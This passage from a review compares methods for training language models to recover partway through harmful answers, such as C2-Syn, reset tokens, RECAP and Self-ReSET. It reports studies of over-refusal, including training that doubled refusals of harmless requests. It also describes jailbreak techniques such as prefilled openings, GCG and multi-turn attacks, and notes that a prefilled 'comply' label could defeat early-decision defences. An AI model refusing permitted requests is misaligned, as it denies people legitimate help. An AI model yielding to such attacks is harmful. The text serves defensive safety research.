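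Twenty prompts and one model are a small sample, though, and several of the eight words also occur in the phrases that the pipeline inserted into the training data. All 16 of those phrases start with "But" or "However". Xu and colleagues varied them to prevent reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training objective by a shortcut instead of learning the intended behaviour. The model may assign "however" a higher probability only because it has learned the usual opening of a correction. In the one case they print in detail, which covers positions 30 to 60 of an answer, "However" is among the five largest increases in probability at one position and "illegal" at two. Most of the other words that became more probable, such as "computer" and "attachment", belong to the harmful answer itself.

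### The cost to general ability

Xu and colleagues report that training reduced general ability by less than 1%, which is roughly true of most of their benchmarks, and several scores rose. But Llama2-Chat's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell by about 5%, from 22.97 to 21.83. Qwen2's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell by a similar proportion, from 8.41 to 7.95.

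Neither fall means much alone, since the GSM8K fall is about 15 of the test's 1,319 problems and Llama2-Chat's MT-Bench score rose from 6.27 to 6.93. But an outside replication makes a small, real decline in general ability more likely. In *ERPO*, an earlier version of the *SAFER* paper, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2 7B on C2-Syn. GSM8K scores fell in both models, as they had in both of the originals, and the four falls ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. MT-Bench scores fell in three of the four models, most for Llama3-Instruct, which dropped from 83.3 to 76.6 on a scale of 100.

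None of the tests that Xu and colleagues ran measured over-refusal. General benchmarks would expose a model that refused everything, but not one that refused to explain how to kill a process on a computer because the question contains the word "kill". C2-Syn may encourage over-refusal because its ranking always puts the safe reply first and the full answer last, so it has no examples in which helping is right. It is also debatable whether some of its requests are harmful, such as one about ending a pregnancy without telling the father, which is legal in many places. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a replacement for DPO in safety training, found that standard methods of this type often lead to over-refusal and make models less useful.

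The limited evidence on whether C2-Syn itself causes over-refusal is reassuring. Feng and colleagues used XSTest, which mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with harmful ones. After training on C2-Syn, the score rose from 88.5 to 94.0 for Llama3-Instruct and from 89.0 to 89.5 for Qwen2. Ordinary DPO on other data reduced Qwen2's score to 53.0, so the test can detect serious damage. However, the score combines answers to harmless requests with refusals of harmful ones, so better refusal of harmful requests could hide a modest increase in over-refusal.

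### Does the training transfer to other models?

Xu and colleagues argue that synthetic preferences are cheap and reusable. The pipeline needs no new human labels, although it relies on the safety labels already in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o calls for the whole project cost about $580. The data also work with any algorithm that learns from pairs. They cite Qwen2 as evidence that one model's corrections can teach another, because it improved after training on text from Llama2-Chat, which belongs to a different model family.

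That evidence shows a gain of only 1.4 points in course-correction itself. GPT-4o was the judge, and its errors could hide a larger gain or produce one this small. The drop in successful GCG attacks is better evidence that something transferred, though what transferred could be a tendency to refuse rather than course-correction.

There is also a reason to expect Llama2-Chat to benefit more. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, varying only the source of the preferred and rejected answers. The source made little difference to general ability, but models became safest when both answers were their own. When the preferred answers came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, but jailbreaks continued to succeed. The researchers concluded that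 the model had learned to tell the two writing styles apart rather than what made an answer safe.

C2-Syn has a version of this problem because Llama2-Chat wrote all the refusals and the corrective part of every correction, while other models in the Llama family wrote the harmful text. A model can therefore satisfy many pairs by favouring Llama2-Chat's style. Qwen2, unlike Llama2-Chat, has to learn from corrections in an unfamiliar style. The experiment can't establish whether this is why Qwen2 gained so little, because it tested only two models and their starting scores were so different. The limitations Xu and colleagues list include the small number of models, possible biases from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the valid corrections that their judge overlooks.

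The replication by Feng and colleagues included a direct test of recovery. They prefilled the model's answer with an agreeable opening, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide, and counted how often a harmful answer followed. They did this with requests from three public collections:

| Requests from | Llama3-Instruct 8B, before | After | Qwen2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 61.9% | 59.6% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
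| HarmBench | 57.5% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.4% | 56.2% | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Every rate fell, but more than half of the prefilled attacks still succeeded after training. For Qwen2, GCG attacks succeeded at least as often as before, whereas their success rate fell by 21 points in the original experiment. Feng and colleagues trained more lightly, which may explain some of the difference. They made one pass over the data instead of three, set β to 0.2, and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

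The figures from before training seem inconsistent with the C2-Eval results, and lighter training can't explain them. On C2-Eval, Llama3-Instruct corrected itself after 96% of the harmful openings and Qwen2 after 85%, yet a prefilled promise to help got a harmful answer from either model more than half the time. One possible reason is that such a promise contains little or no harmful detail, so the model has less to react to than after 40 tokens of harmful instructions. Another is that C2-Eval counts any correction within 32 tokens, even if the model would have returned to the harmful answer afterwards, whereas Feng and colleagues judged whether the response was harmful.

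## How other ways of teaching recovery compare

C2-Syn teaches recovery indirectly, by ranking whole answers. Most other methods give the model the start of a harmful answer and train it to continue with a fixed refusal, a signal to discard the answer, or any safe ending that earns a reward. Several studies of these methods include controls that the C2-Syn experiment lacked.

### Refusing partway through

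Qi and colleagues tried the simplest method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that gained most from C2-Syn. They used 256 harmful requests *x*, each with a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. Half the time, the model learned to give the refusal straight after the request. Otherwise, the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer came in between, with *k* drawn at random from 1 to 100. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests *x*′ with its own original answers *y*′. The loss is

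L = 0.2 · E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h≤ₖ) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

where E is the average over examples. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the loss never rewards the model for writing them. The examples read strangely because the refusal can interrupt the harmful answer in mid-sentence, without the "However" that C2-Syn would insert.

When an answer began with five tokens of harmful text, the training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on HEx-PHI requests from 36.5% to 18.4%. General usefulness declined slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

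Extra practice at ordinary refusal could explain part of the improvement, since half the examples had no prefix. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without harmful prefixes in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, and the prefixes made the models much harder to attack by prefilling. C2-Syn needs a similar control to separate recovery from stronger refusal.

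### Discarding the answer

When a model refuses partway through an answer, the harmful opening stays on the user's screen. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding a reset token to the model's vocabulary. After writing this token, the model starts a new answer, and the software deletes everything before it. The model can still read the deleted text as it writes the replacement. Even a late correction can then protect the user, provided the software shows nothing until the model has finished. Versions from 2025 and 2026 rewrite only the faulty part of an answer.

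Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees a request and an unsafe prefix and learns to write the reset token followed by a safe answer. A classifier checks that the prefix is already recognizably unsafe. The second stage is DPO. Some preference pairs favour an answer that starts badly and resets over the complete unsafe answer. Others favour an uninterrupted safe answer over one that resets needlessly and becomes unsafe. C2-Syn has no examples in which changing course is the mistake.

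Zhang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B to use a reset token, and compared them with models trained on the same data without resets. On 1,033 harmful requests, the reset token reduced unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma. The difference was larger when they prefilled an agreeable opening, where the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6% for Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% for Gemma. AutoDAN attacks still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma.

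The Llama model reset on about half of the harmful requests, although the comparison model answered only one in twenty unsafely. Many resets therefore probably discarded safe openings. On these requests, users would wait about a second longer for the first useful word. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

### Is DPO the wrong tool?

Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusal. Let ρ(y) be the probability of an answer under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. For a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the size of each DPO update is proportional to

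w = ρ(y_l)^β / [ ρ(y_w)^β + ρ(y_l)^β ]

At the start, both ratios are 1 and *w* is 0.5. Suppose β is 1 and training makes the safe answer 10% less likely and the harmful one 90% less likely. Then *w* is 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, a fifth of its starting value, so training has little further effect even though the safe answer is less likely than before. DPO needs only a wide gap between the two answers, which it can achieve by suppressing the harmful one. The lost probability may go to a third answer that is also harmful. Supervised training on the safe answer doesn't weaken in this way.

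They then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B by several methods on the same 400 harmful requests. Their own dual-objective method combines supervised refusals after harmful prefixes with a separate loss that makes harmful answers less likely. A weighted version puts more emphasis on the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". The table gives attack success rates:

| Training | Llama, prefilled | Llama, GCG | Gemma, prefilled | Gemma, GCG |
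|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 34.6% | 19.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Supervised refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual-objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| Dual-objective, weighted | 3.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

DPO did clearly worse than supervised refusals after a harmful prefix, but about as well against GCG. It also made safe tokens after a harmful prefix less likely than in the original model, as expected from the argument about *w*.

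This suggests that C2-Syn might teach recovery better through supervised training on the corrective part of its answers than through DPO. The inference is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues' pairs contrast a safe answer with a harmful one, whereas many of C2-Syn's pairs contrast an early correction with a late one. Zhao and colleagues cite C2-Syn but did not test it. Feng and colleagues trained on it in their replication, but only with DPO, and there appears to be no test of it with any other method.

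The reset-token results also complicate the case against DPO. After supervised training alone, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model reset on 0.2% of harmful requests, and adding DPO raised this to 49.9%. Their models started without safety training and were trained on nine ordinary examples for every safety example, while Zhao and colleagues started from chat models that could already refuse harmful requests. DPO may work well once supervised training has introduced the new behaviour, but Xu and colleagues used DPO without that first step.

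### Harm that a model registers but doesn't act on

Training on prefixes of up to 100 tokens might protect a model only up to about that depth. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this with much longer prefixes, taken from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They counted the model as refusing if it used a typical refusal phrase within its next 50 tokens.

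After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused in 0% to 1.3% of cases, depending on the collection of requests. A version trained to refuse midway, using Qi and colleagues' method, refused in 47% to 61%, so the training carried over to longer prefixes, but not reliably. The trained model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens also fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the sort of training developers routinely do when they adapt an open model.

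The researchers then brought refusals back without retraining. In refusal training, the refusal comes directly after the marker that opens the model's turn. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished answer, inserts the marker again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original continue. With this check, the ordinary Gemma model refused 79% to 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Without the repeated marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with it the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500.

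Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognize harm in their own answers even as they continue them. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker. It separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. When they used the probe to decide whether to stop an answer, it detected nearly every harmful one, even 2,500 tokens in.

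The probe shows that the activity contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. The returning refusals are better evidence of use, since they are the model's own behaviour. Even so, the marker may work by putting the model back at the start of a turn, where its refusal training is strongest, with plenty of harmful text now in its context. That would fit shallow alignment well, and it wouldn't require the model to have been judging its answer all along. On either reading, the model can still refuse deep into a harmful answer, but it doesn't use that ability at the right moment.

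Like an outside filter, the repeated marker protects only where someone keeps it running.

### Rewarding recovery in reasoning models

A reasoning model can go wrong in its reasoning, before its answer begins. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% when they gave it the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning about harmful requests.

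Their method, RECAP, trains models to escape from such starts through reinforcement learning. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and a reward *R* scores each attempt by its final answer alone. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

RECAP begins half of the safety prompts with 500 words of bad reasoning from another model and trains only the tokens that follow. The model has to find a correction that leads to a safe answer, because it isn't given one to copy. Harmless prompts begin with reasoning that leans towards refusal, and the model is rewarded for helping. Unlike C2-Syn, this gives the model practice at recovering from excessive caution.

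Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of safe answers after unsafe reasoning was 98.70% with RECAP and 79.23% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, with no prefix, the scores were 88.75 and 72.90. Over-refusal did not increase. On XSTest's harmless requests, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the model's helpfulness score from 90.40 to 78.00, while the RECAP model scored 91.87.

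Two further experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the unsafe reasoning in the prefixes with safe reasoning, the model did worse than it did without prefixes, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the text it was given. The gain therefore depends on giving the model unsafe reasoning to recover from. The researchers also varied the share of safety prompts that began with a prefix. Prefixing all of them worked better than prefixing none but worse than prefixing half, because a model that always starts from reasoning it didn't write gets no practice at starting safely itself.

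RECAP's model also appears to recover when nobody has planted a mistake. On WildJailbreak, it paused to reconsider its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. After a planted unsafe start, its first reconsideration came in the last quarter of its own reasoning 12% of the time. A correction that late would be nearly useless in a visible answer, but in reasoning it can still lead to a safe answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning may still find the harmful details, which RECAP's reward doesn't penalize.

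### Borrowed mistakes or the model's own?

RECAP's unsafe reasoning comes from other models, so it raises the same concern as C2-Eval's borrowed prefixes. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should practise on its own mistakes, which change as training proceeds. After each attempt, a separate safety model finds where the reasoning first becomes unsafe. The software cuts the reasoning there and stores the unsafe beginning. The model starts new attempts from these beginnings and is rewarded for a safe final answer. The store holds only 256 items and discards the oldest, so the model keeps practising on recent mistakes.

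Zhang and colleagues also tested RECAP, and their results conflict with those of its creators. All the scores below are for WildJailbreak, where higher is safer:

| Model | Tested by | Before training | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (distilled) | Peng and colleagues | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | – |
| Llama 8B (distilled) | Zhang and colleagues | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
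| Qwen3-4B | Peng and colleagues | – | 80.72 | 90.65 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

(RL stands for reinforcement learning. "Distilled" means that the model learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.)

Both teams found that RECAP helped the Llama model. On Qwen3, Peng and colleagues report a gain of ten points at 4 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues report none at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model's fall from 82.8 to 80.2 could be chance, since the test used only 250 prompts. But RECAP also did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the other three jailbreak collections, so the lack of a gain is probably real in that setup.

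Scores can be compared safely only within each study, because the setups differed in many ways. RECAP's code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version. They trained it for six passes over 3,000 prompts, some of them from WildJailbreak's training set. Peng and colleagues made one pass over a mixture that was mostly mathematics and did not include WildJailbreak. The teams' scoring must also have differed, because the untrained Llama model got 24.40 in one study and 48.8 in the other.

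Zhang and colleagues believe that fixed, borrowed mistakes help less as models become better at reasoning, because the mistakes resemble the models' own reasoning less. One result from Peng and colleagues counts against this. They trained Qwen3-4B on unsafe reasoning from a small Llama model and then on reasoning from a Qwen model, and the scores were almost identical. Resemblance to the model's own style evidently didn't matter much there, though it might at 8 billion parameters.

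Self-ReSET's lead of nearly 15 points over RECAP on Qwen3-8B is too large to be due to chance. When the models had to answer after a complete piece of unsafe reasoning, Self-ReSET's model answered safely 81.1% of the time and RECAP's 40.6%, an even larger gap. However, this test favours Self-ReSET because the unsafe reasoning was the kind of self-generated text that Self-ReSET trains on.

### Deciding before answering

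*ShallowDefend* argues that if the first few tokens largely determine the rest of an answer, developers should use them for an explicit safety decision instead of spreading safety through the whole answer. Its model first assesses what the user really wants, then writes a label, either "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. In the simpler of two versions, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its label is right for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless, so training needs no judge to score the reply.

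This training is meant to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. Averaged over five collections of such attacks, it raised the share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Supervised training on the same conversations reached 75.9% and 59.9%. The larger gains came with considerably more refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

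The case for an early decision is strongest for these gradual attacks, because midway refusals did little against them in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Supervised training on refusals after harmful prefixes worked well against prefilling, but it cut the success rate of attacks over several messages on Llama-3-8B only from 52.1% to 51.1%. In such a conversation, the model's own answer may never look clearly harmful.

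But *ShallowDefend* did not compare its method with any that teaches midway recovery, and deciding early has an obvious weakness against prefilled answers, which recovery handles well. When the researchers forced the label to "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. If the reply follows the label that closely, an attacker who can prefill the answer could presumably supply "comply" instead. The model would then need a way to recover from the attacker's label.
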